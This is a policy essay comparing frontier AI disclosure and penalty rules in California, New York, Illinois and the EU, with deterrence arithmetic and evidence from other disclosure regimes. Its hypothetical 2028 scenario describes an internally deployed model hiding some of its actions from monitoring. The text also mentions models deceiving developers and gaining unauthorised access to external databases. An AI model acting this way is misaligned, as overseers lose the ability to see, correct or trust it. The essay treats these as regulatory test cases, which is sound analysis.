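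The case is convincing as an argument about where to begin, provided that verification follows, but SB 53 requires little of it. The law gives California's Office of Emergency Services no duty to review frameworks or the assessments behind them. A developer must describe how it approaches the use of third-party assessors but need not use any. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in either California's law or New York's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, presents the Illinois audit requirement as a new step because the earlier laws rely on what developers write about themselves. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its means of evaluation, so the disagreement is more about how long the state can trust developers without verifying their claims than about the law's current state.

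### What the published documents leave out

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in laws that make developers disclose their training data. Lawmakers require information that is not enough for their stated purpose (the specification gap). They require it without the means to check its accuracy (the enforcement gap). They also assume that disclosure will change how companies behave or improve public understanding (the impact gap).

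California's training-data law, AB 2013, shows the specification gap. It requires developers to disclose whether their data sets include personal information. If a developer says yes, a woman who wants to know whether her own medical records are included still can't tell. She would need some way to search the data. She can't find out by asking the model either, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it when asked.

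Safety disclosures have much the same defect, because a summary of the developer's assessment gives the state only the developer's conclusion about how dangerous a model is. An official who doubted that conclusion would need to know which questions the testers asked the model, how many attempts they allowed, and whether they had switched off its safeguards. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York require risk summaries but not the underlying evaluation data. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 gives no official an express right to read it.

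The impact gap applies less neatly here. Shen and colleagues draw on research about ordinary consumers, including Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that most people find the many mandatory disclosures they receive neither comprehensible nor useful. They also cite a study of 18 transparency policies by Fung and colleagues, which found that public disclosures were often ineffective or even counterproductive. Few consumers will ever read a safety framework, but a handful of specialists could find a weak point in one and publicise it. They can do little else, since none of the three state acts lets them sue.

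Those specialists would also be judging the company against a standard it wrote itself. SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The developer defines the thresholds, describes how it will respond to them, and reports whether it did so. Because a developer can be penalized for breaking its framework, a company that commits to halting at a precise threshold takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Fixed rules would remove the incentive to be vague, but they would bring the rigidity that Bailey warns about. The requirement to justify changes helps a little, because it keeps a developer from quietly deleting an awkward promise, but it does nothing about promises the developer never made.

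SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves more hidden than the summaries do. The theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, counts only if it results in death or injury. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. Such an intrusion would normally fall outside the definition too if it injured nobody and did not involve deceiving the developer. They recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which is hard to do without changing the definition.

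### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a working AI system available only within the organisation that built it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these models read the company's private code, change experimental software or start training runs. A customer's chatbot can do none of this. Customers, journalists and rivals generate evidence about a released model whether or not its developer cooperates, but nobody outside the company does so for an internal model.

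Kwon and Casper call the result circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. The problem starts with jurisdiction, because the company holds the records that would show whether its training run crossed the compute threshold. California has no register of developers, and the registers in New York and Illinois will identify the companies but not the systems they use internally. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so to show that an internal model is covered, DIGIT may need to know where the servers are and which employees use it.

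Even with a broad power to demand documents, officials must already know which company to investigate. This would be true under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, which would let them request code, data and even model weights. In addition, Kwon and Casper find that the bill's enforcement provisions apply only once a developer releases a system externally.

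An imaginary developer is large enough to be covered by all four laws and has staff in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin. In 2028, after the last Illinois duties have taken effect, it finishes a model well above the compute threshold and decides not to sell it. Employees in all four offices start using the model on 1 February to write code and run experiments. In April the company fine-tunes the model and lets it launch training runs by itself. On 10 May staff discover that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring system, and conclude the same day that this materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody outside the company has suffered harm. The table assumes that the company files its quarterly summaries at the end of March and June.

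| Event in 2028 | California | New York | Illinois | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: internal use begins | No report on the model | No report on the model; the company is on the register | No report on the model; the company is on the register | General safety framework, if the company has signed the code; coverage of the model is uncertain |
| 31 March: quarterly filing | Summary of any internal-risk assessment | The same | The same | No quarterly filing |
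| April: new training and permissions | Nothing until the next summary | Nothing until the next summary | Nothing until the next summary | Possible reassessment, if the act applies and the company judges the change material |
| 10 May: staff discover the deception | Report due by 25 May | Report due by 13 May | Report due by 13 May | Report only if this is a "serious incident" |

The three states receive no transparency report because their acts define deployment as making a model available to a third party. The company's published framework must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but none of the acts defines "extensively". Officials may therefore first learn of the model from a summary the company wrote, two months after employees began using it. The April changes could matter more than anything in that summary, but they create no separate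 duty to report.

The European column is uncertain because the act's provisions support different readings. Kwon and Casper read them as covering AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. However, recital 97 excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The same recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Even if the act covers the model, its definition of a serious incident depends on outcomes such as death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so deception that has hurt nobody may not qualify. The Commission could demand documents at any time if it had a reason to do so.

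The public would be the last to learn of the incident. All three state agencies publish only anonymised totals of the incidents they have reviewed, and the totals for 2028 would not be due until about January 2029. A reader might learn from them that one model had deceived its developer, but not which model or which developer.

All of these dates depend on the staff noticing the deception and agreeing about what it means. If they don't notice, no deadline starts to run. If the safety team thinks the risk has materially increased and its managers disagree, the company may file nothing. Officials would then depend on a member of that team contacting them directly. Neither the California act nor the Illinois act protects an engineer on another team who spots the hidden actions. In California, that engineer would have to rely on the general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected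 violations.

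## Sanctions and rewards, and how large they must be

If the company in that example knew it had to report the deception and didn't, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois could each seek the same for a first violation. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue could pay all three penalties with little effect on its finances. None of the three acts expressly lets an official order the developer to stop using the model.

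A penalty for non-disclosure applies when a company withholds, delays or falsifies information, even if its models are safe. A company can face a penalty for unsafe conduct even if it reported everything. A power to halt lets officials forbid or stop a model's training, internal use or release.

### What the four laws allow

AGORA's copy of SB 53 has a single penalty clause. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the last of these violations concerns unsafe conduct, and it applies only if the developer had promised to act more safely. The act exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

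New York's first version was much harsher. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, along with court orders (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1422*, 2026). It also barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1421*). The amendments of March 2026 repealed all of this. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for the same four breaches as in California.

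Illinois set the same penalty amounts as New York and made a fifth breach punishable, failing to hire the annual auditor, as National Law Review confirms in its account of the signed act.

The EU's AI Act caps every fine on a provider of general-purpose models at 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the act's rules. It can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information under Article 91, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate under Article 92. The provider may respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

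The two European figures, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #11* interprets the act's fines as based on the turnover of the whole corporate group. On that reading, a developer owned by a group with a turnover of €400 billion would face a maximum fine of €12 billion, while an independent laboratory with billions from investors but hardly any sales would face a maximum of €15 million.

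Only the EU's act contains a real power to halt a model. *Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and a provider that refuses risks the 3% fine. The power applies to the European market and does not expressly cover training or internal use. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it, and it might try to use this power on an unreleased model.

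New York and Illinois prohibit developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but the specific sanction is a daily penalty, not a halt to operations. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets it at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, and Illinois has the same daily rate. A developer could ignore the prohibition for a year for about $365,000 in daily penalties.

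| Law | Penalty for non-disclosure | Penalty for unsafe conduct | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | The same, but only for breaking the developer's own framework | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, only for breaking the developer's own framework | None, beyond the bar on operating without a statement |
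| Illinois Safety Measures Act | As in New York, and for a missing audit | As in New York | As in New York |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The same, for breaking the act's rules | Restriction, withdrawal or recall on the European market |

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker recalled in his Nobel lecture that he was once late for a student's examination at Columbia University and had to choose between a paid car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the likelihood of a ticket and its size, and parked on the street. His article "Crime and Punishment" (1968) turned this reasoning into a theory of law enforcement. In its simplest form, a fine deters a breach only if

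p × F > G

where p is the probability of punishment, F is the fine and G is what the offender gains from the breach.

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by releasing a model a few weeks before its framework allows, and has a 50% chance of being punished. (These figures, and those in the worked examples below, are assumptions.) The fine must then exceed $200 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. The table compares a single $1 million fine with the European maximum of $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

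| Assumed gain | Fine needed if p = ½ | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Expected cost of a $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | More than $200 million | $0.5 million, too small | $300 million, enough |
| $1 billion | More than $2 billion | $0.5 million, too small | $300 million, too small |

A $1 million fine cannot deter a breach worth more than $1 million, even if punishment is certain. The $600 million fine deters the smaller breach if the chance of punishment is above one in six, but it cannot deter the larger one at any probability. New York's original fines of $10 million and $30 million would not have deterred either breach.

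The European result also depends on the Commission imposing a fine near the maximum. In 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under a different EU law, a record at the time, but only a little over a quarter of the maximum that law allowed. A quarter of $600 million is $150 million, which at even odds has an expected cost of $75 million, so the developer would release early.

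The probability of one half is also optimistic. Someone has to notice the breach and get the evidence to an official who can act, and that official has to sue and win. If the chances of detection and of a suit are each one half and the chance of winning is four fifths, the overall probability is one fifth and the fine must exceed $500 million. In *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that opacity can make legal requirements for AI hard to enforce, and expects better information to make regulators' work easier. By raising the probability of a successful suit, disclosure duties allow a smaller fine to deter the same breach.

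Becker's condition leaves out other important reasons to comply. If a court found that a developer had lied about safety, the developer could lose customers and staff worth far more than $1 million, so a small fine can matter because of what it makes public. Managers may also obey the law because they think they should. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested Becker's theory of deterrence on the chief executives of Australian nursing homes in 1991 and found little support for it.

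A small fine can even increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated it as the price of extra childcare. Company boards may respond differently, but a $1 million cap does give them a figure to budget for.

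### Counting violations

The American caps apply to each violation, so a prosecutor who can count many violations can ask for much more. California would need 201 violations at the maximum penalty to exceed $200 million. New York and Illinois would need 68, because later violations carry a maximum penalty of $3 million each.

Courts have accepted very large counts of violations under other laws. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the court accepted some 240,000 violations, counting items such as printed brochures. It struck out the penalties for sales conversations with doctors because the state had no evidence of what the sales staff said.

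SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a developer breaks its framework for 200 days, the Attorney General could argue for 200 violations and the company for one. The New York and Illinois acts give the company a good argument, because they set a daily penalty only for missing disclosure statements. An unfiled incident report looks like a single violation in any of the three states. A false safety claim repeated in many documents could more plausibly be counted as many violations.

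California's vetoed 2024 bill avoided this problem by tying the penalty to the cost of the computing power used in training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the ceilings as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If training cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. With an even chance of being fined, a developer that stood to gain $100 million from a violation would not be deterred by the first amount but would be by the second.

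### Liability and harms larger than the company

Anyone a developer injures can sue it for damages, whatever the regulator does. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that such lawsuits already give voluntary safety standards some legal force, because American courts can find a company negligent for falling short of reasonable practice even if its whole industry does the same. Their example is a tugboat owner who lost a case in 1932 because his boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could likewise hold a developer to a published standard that it never formally adopted.

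Liability penalizes unsafe conduct only after someone suffers harm and proves that the developer's carelessness caused it, so it does little about near misses. New York's act expressly leaves a developer free to argue that another person was responsible for the harm.

The deterrent effect of damages also weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a model with a small chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $300 million precaution would reduce that chance by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society (1% of $100 billion). But the company can't lose more than the $20 billion it has, so the precaution is worth only $200 million to its owners, and they will not pay for it. Raising damages further above the company's worth would not change their decision. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

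Compulsory insurance would help, since insurers would charge careless developers more, but insurers also have limited funds. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become much larger disasters, so that a developer pays for the risk while it still can. Officials could also punish dangerous acts before any accident, but they would need to know about them in time and have a standard for what counts as dangerous.

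### Personal liability and court orders

A fine on the company falls on its shareholders, who may not have known about the breach. The executive who ordered an early release may already have collected a bonus for it. Making executives personally liable penalizes the people who make the decisions. It also avoids some of the judgment-proof problem, because a manager may fear prison or a ban from the industry even if the company is close to bankruptcy.

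The three state acts penalise developers but not their executives. Other laws punish individuals too, mainly for offences involving information. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information request. If the company doesn't comply, that manager can be prosecuted unless they took reasonable steps to prevent this. A similar rule for frontier AI would require a developer's chief executive to sign the quarterly summary of internal risks. But executives who fear prosecution may avoid asking their safety teams questions if they would have to report the answers.

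A court order can require a company to change its conduct, and a judge can punish disobedience with fines that keep rising. An order can also remove the company's gain directly, which a fine does only indirectly. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app Everalbum of deceiving its users and made it delete facial recognition models it had built with their pictures. If a developer knows it will have to withdraw a model it released too early, its gain (G in Becker's condition) shrinks, and a much smaller fine is enough to deter it.

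New York's final penalty clause no longer mentions court orders, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that the act preserves remedies under existing law. An older state statute lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop persistently illegal business conduct. SB 53 has a similar provision, and California's unfair competition law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. Both Attorneys General could therefore argue for a court order, though they would have to convince a judge that legislators who set only a modest fine did not mean to exclude stronger remedies.

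### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators rarely begin with the heaviest sanction they have. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, which is widest because officials use it most often. The levels above it are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and its permanent withdrawal. Officials start near the bottom, move up if the company resists, and come back down when it cooperates.

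The milder steps depend on the harsher ones. A company takes a warning letter seriously if it expects a fine to follow, and it pays the fine and reforms if it might otherwise lose its licence. If companies don't believe the regulator would use its most severe sanction, they can ignore the milder steps. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a regulator with a severe sanction available could rely mostly on persuasion and would seldom have to use the sanction.

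A regulator also needs sanctions between persuasion and closing a company down. If closure is its only sanction, it will hardly ever use it, and companies know this. California's SB 53 lacks sanctions at the other end of the scale. If persuasion fails, the Attorney General can sue for $1 million, but the law provides nothing stronger. The EU comes closer to a graduated system. Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. Fines and withdrawal from the market come later.

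The European Commission's most severe sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, may still lack credibility. By the time the Commission wants to use it, hospitals, banks and government offices may depend on the model and would suffer along with the developer. The Commission would find it easier to restrict one dangerous feature or delay a release.

The pyramid also assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other again and that the early breaches will be survivable. If the first breach is catastrophic, a warning letter comes too late to prevent the harm. Braithwaite later described starting at the bottom of the pyramid as a presumption that officials can override. This answers the objection if officials can recognise the exceptional cases in time.

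### Rewards

A regulator can also reward a company that behaves well. If the company loses a reward R when officials catch it in a breach, deterrence requires p × (F + R) > G. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of being caught. A $1 million fine and the loss of a $200 million government contract would then cost it $100.5 million on average, just enough to deter the $100 million breach that the fine alone could not.

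A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. In the EU, the Commission must take commitments under the voluntary code into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies a modest reason to sign. Kierans and colleagues propose a larger incentive, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident. A federal body would certify developers that document their safety work thoroughly, and a cap on liability would encourage developers to apply. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear cap does not reduce the risk of harm. A cap can also weaken the incentive to prevent damage above it, so certification has to prevent more damage than the lost liability would have.

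A safe harbour is worth only as much as the penalty it removes, so California can't offer much by promising to waive a $1 million fine. The federal-equivalence clauses in the state acts offer even less, because a developer that chooses to follow a designated federal standard and then fails to meet it still violates the state act.

Government contracts can be a far larger reward. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and a government buyer could make such contracts conditional on receiving test results that no statute entitles it to see. But the department that buys the software seldom regulates it, and may care more about getting a capable model quickly than about disclosure. A contract can even reduce disclosure, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between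 a developer and a federal body.

Governments can reward companies with expertise that is hard to buy elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced that they had built a filter to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, a subject on which the government holds secrets that private companies aren't allowed to hold. An institute that tests models by agreement can attract developers by offering such expertise, even if it has no power to punish them. But withholding this help is a poor threat, because it would make an uncooperative developer's models more dangerous to everyone.

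Lighter inspection rewards companies with good records and lets a small staff concentrate on the others, but the regulator will be slower to notice if a good company gets worse. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission warns that developers that do not sign the code of practice may receive more requests for information and access. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has long exempted sites with strong safety programmes from routine inspections. In 2009 Congress's audit office found that controls on this scheme were weak and that some sites had kept their status after workers died.

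### Whether heavy sanctions drive developers away

Companies and some scholars warn that heavy sanctions discourage people from volunteering information. Evidence from Danish air traffic control supports this. Controllers who reported a near collision used to risk punishment for their part in it, and they filed 15 reports in a year. In 2001 Denmark gave controllers who promptly reported their own mistakes immunity from prosecution and discipline, with exceptions such as gross negligence. They filed 980 reports in the first year, according to Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the national air traffic control company. Many of the new reports probably concerned minor events, but such a large increase is hard to explain without the change in the law.

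Denmark removed most of the penalty for making a mistake, but its new law made it an offence not to report one.

The arithmetic supports this choice. Suppose a developer has broken a safety rule and will certainly pay a penalty C if it confesses. If it hides the breach, it has a probability q of being discovered and then paying both C and a further penalty N for non-disclosure. It does better to confess only if C < q × (C + N). With C at $100 million and q at one quarter, N must exceed $300 million. If the two penalties are equal, the developer does better to confess only if discovery is more likely than not. If the regulator waives C, even a small N is enough. All four frontier AI laws set the same maximum penalty for hiding a breach as for committing one. This is poorly suited to frontier AI regulators, which don't usually discover breaches themselves.

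Evidence from American environmental law complicates the case for leniency, because companies accepted it partly out of fear of enforcement. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. "Coerced Confessions" (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, and also if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement action.

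The politics of frontier AI offer weaker evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists changes made to address opposition, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropping independent audits and exempting good-faith mistakes. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups remained opposed. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, although it required the audits that California had dropped and tripled the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Companies' objections affect what legislators pass, but a company that lobbies against a fine may still cooperate once the fine is law. The Illinois penalty is also too small to show whether OpenAI and Anthropic would accept a heavy one.

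## Whether disclosure can be required without the power to sanction or reward

Britain's AI Security Institute has no penalty to threaten developers with, heavy or light, and they still let it test their models. Perhaps a public body can obtain disclosure without any power to punish or reward. Or perhaps developers have shown the institute only what they were willing to show. An argument with four premises supports the more pessimistic view:

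1. To require something of a company is to control a consequence of its refusal.
2. Disclosing unfavourable facts costs a developer something.
3. A developer that competes with others discloses such facts only if withholding them would cost it more.
4. A regulator that can neither punish nor reward controls no such consequence.

It follows that such a regulator receives only what the developer would have volunteered.

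Becker's condition for deterring a breach can be adapted to silence. A developer discloses if

V + p × S > D

where D is the cost of disclosing, V is what the developer gains by being open (customers' trust, for instance), S is the sanction for withholding or the reward it would lose, and p is the probability of suffering that loss. Suppose disclosure would cost a developer a $50 million contract, and its reputation for openness is worth $10 million. The expected sanction must then exceed $40 million. If S is zero, the developer discloses only when V is greater than D, and in that case it had reason to disclose before anyone asked. This reasoning assumes that the regulator's request leaves V and D as they were, which is not always true.

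### Duties that nobody enforces

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic reason for not defining a requirement by its penalty. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a gunman who orders someone to hand over money. The threat obliges the victim to pay, but the victim has no obligation to. A taxpayer has an obligation even in a year when the tax office audits nobody. In Hart's sense, a legislature can require disclosure without attaching any penalty to it. Someone who doubts the value of such a requirement can accept this and still argue that companies won't reliably disclose damaging facts if refusing has no consequence.

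People often obey laws without expecting punishment. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to about 800 of them again a year later. Their belief that the authorities were legitimate was a better predictor of whether they said they obeyed everyday laws than their fear of getting caught. But these were individuals describing their own parking and speeding. Two disclosure laws with little or no enforcement provide better evidence about organisations.

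Section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. A business may lawfully state that it has done nothing. There is no fine for failing to comply. The government can seek an injunction, but it has never done so, according to *Significant reforms to modern slavery reporting requirements*, an analysis by the law firm CMS of reforms proposed in 2026.

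Most large companies published a statement anyway. The Financial Reporting Council's *Modern slavery reporting practices in the UK* (2022), researched by Lancaster University, examined 100 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange's main market. Ten had no statement, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *UK Modern Slavery Act*, a five-year review by the campaign group Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, put persistent non-compliance at 40% of companies. Investors watch listed companies, which may explain part of the difference.

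The statements were poor. The campaign group found that many were general and did not address the risks in the company's sector or region. The Lancaster researchers found a "disturbing disconnection" between the statements and the same companies' annual reports.

LeBaron and Rühmkorf (2017), in *Steering CSR Through Home State Regulation*, compared the Modern Slavery Act 2015 with the Bribery Act 2010, under which a company commits a crime if it fails to prevent bribery on its behalf. According to *How to spur corporate accountability through modern slavery legislation*, a summary from SPERI, a research institute at the University of Sheffield, companies wrote stricter rules for their suppliers about bribery than about forced labour, and their sustainability reports covered bribery better. This fits the pessimist's claim that disclosure duties need sanctions behind them, but it does not isolate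 the effect of the penalty, because the Bribery Act also regulates conduct as well as paperwork and companies had had five more years to adapt to it.

The British government has since proposed stricter rules than the original ones. A bill it introduced on 30 June 2026 would prescribe what modern slavery statements must contain and allow penalties of up to 1% of turnover or £1 million, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *UK modern slavery reporting* (2026).

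American law on clinical trials has allowed large fines from the start, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has hardly used its powers. Under a 2007 act, the sponsors of certain trials, usually companies or universities, must post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. A regulation that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the act covers and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day.

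In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the registry and applied the regulation's criteria to every entry. They found that 4,209 trials were due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and on time or late for 63.8%. The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018. DeVito and his colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any fine.

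The deadline still had an effect. Sponsors, especially companies, posted many more results as it approached. But among sponsors that missed it, companies were more likely to leave the trial unreported. Compliance may also have improved over time. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell, Peterson and colleagues, 2015) found that sponsors reported only 13.4% of trials within a year. That study included some trials that the law did not cover, so the real improvement was probably smaller than the two percentages suggest.

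Carelessness seems to explain much of the missing information. Trials sponsored by the US government, which has no share price to protect, were the least likely to report on time, with only 31.4% doing so. The odds of reporting on time were nearly 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who advise sponsors, mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". The registry data cannot show how much of the non-reporting is deliberate.

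The FDA's warnings have usually worked. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used freedom of information requests to obtain 57 letters the agency had sent about missing results since 2013. More than 90% of the recipients then reported, half of them within about three weeks. Three sponsors that still hadn't reported received a formal notice, and all three did so within a month. The agency chose whom to warn, so other sponsors might have responded less well. Because the letters mentioned fines and prosecution, they show that a threat can work with little effort, even from an agency that had never carried it out, but they don't show that sponsors will respond to a request with no threat behind it.

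The FDA tried something closer to a plain request on 30 March 2026, when it asked more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers for "voluntary compliance", though it also reminded them that regulatory action could follow. By the agency's own count, 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered still had no results (FDA, 2026).

### When silence counts as bad news

Companies withhold bad news more often than good news, which makes gaps in disclosure a bigger problem for a regulator. Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, examined trials of neuropsychiatric drugs that the FDA later approved. In the group that predated the 2007 act, all 72 trials with positive results were published with an accurate interpretation. Of the 29 others, 10 were never published and 7 were published with a misleading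 interpretation.

After the act, sponsors posted results for all 41 of the trials it covered, and journals published a misleading account of only one of the six that weren't positive. The numbers are small, but the posting rate was far higher than the 63.8% for trials in general, and these sponsors were seeking FDA approval for a drug, which is about as large a reward as a regulator can offer.

Economists have argued that companies will reveal bad news anyway, because customers will infer it from their silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and others later named the process "unravelling". Suppose five developers each know their model's safety score, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and customers can check any published score. Customers assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones.

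If nobody publishes, customers assume each developer has the average score of 3, so the developers with scores of 4 and 5 do better by publishing. The remaining three average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and every customer now knows its score without any action by a regulator.

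The argument needs several conditions, and frontier AI meets few of them:

- Disclosure must be cheap. If publishing costs the equivalent of 1.2 points, the developer with a 5 publishes, then the one with a 4, and the process stops. The other three stay silent.
- Customers must know that the developer has the information. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some managers really have nothing to report, those with bad news can hide among them. A developer that has not tested its model for a dangerous ability looks the same from outside as one that has tested it and disliked the result.
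- Customers must notice the silence and draw the right conclusion. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game, published in 2021, in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or not. Players with low numbers often kept quiet, and the others guessed too high.
- What companies publish must be true. In 1994 the FDA sampled food products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, as Shen and colleagues recount.

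The last condition weakens the unravelling argument against the pessimist. A developer with a score of 1 could publish a 5 unless customers could check the figure or a court would punish the lie. Unravelling therefore depends on someone having the power to punish false claims, unless outsiders can verify the claims for themselves.

In real markets, only some sellers disclose voluntarily. Alan Mathios, an economist at Cornell University, studied salad dressings sold before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994. Before the change, producers voluntarily labeled the low-fat dressings but not most of the high-fat ones. The high-fat dressings lost market share once labels were required, so shoppers had not fully understood what a missing label meant.

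A regulator without penalties can still make a developer's silence more revealing. If it puts the same question to every developer on the same day and publishes which ones answered, a developer can no longer claim that nobody asked. This changes V in the inequality above, so the regulator may receive more information than developers would have volunteered. DeVito and his colleagues similarly run a public website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. They can identify these trials because sponsors must register a trial near its start, long before the results are due.

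### What competition does to disclosure

Competition can make it cheaper for a developer to withhold information than to disclose it. Shen and colleagues give the example of California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013. A developer that ignores it risks a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation under another state law. Obeying it, however, may give evidence to people who want to sue the developer over copyright or privacy for far larger sums. They conclude that some developers may rationally prefer to break the law.

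Companies don't always make this calculation, so the pessimist overstates the case. Many of the trial sponsors who reported on time, with no prospect of a fine, must have had unwelcome results. But a developer's managers answer to investors, and a manager who volunteers alarming test results while rivals stay quiet makes a careful company look dangerous.

A duty that applies to everyone reduces this disadvantage, because customers can compare one company's bad news with another's. In the inequality, D falls for each developer when the others disclose too. Some managers may welcome a rule that lets them be candid without giving rivals an advantage. This benefit does not depend on the size of the fine, but it does require rivals to comply. A single developer that stays silent can still profit from doing so, and others may follow if the regulator cannot act against it.

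### Consequences that other people impose

A regulator with no sanctions of its own may still benefit from sanctions imposed by others, most obviously customers. Kun gives the example of computer networking companies, which submit their products to an industry-funded laboratory for testing because nobody will buy a wireless hotspot that connects to only some devices. He doubts that market pressure is strong enough to do the same for AI. One reason is that the buyer of a faulty hotspot suffers from the fault, while most victims of an AI-caused catastrophe would never have been the developer's customers.

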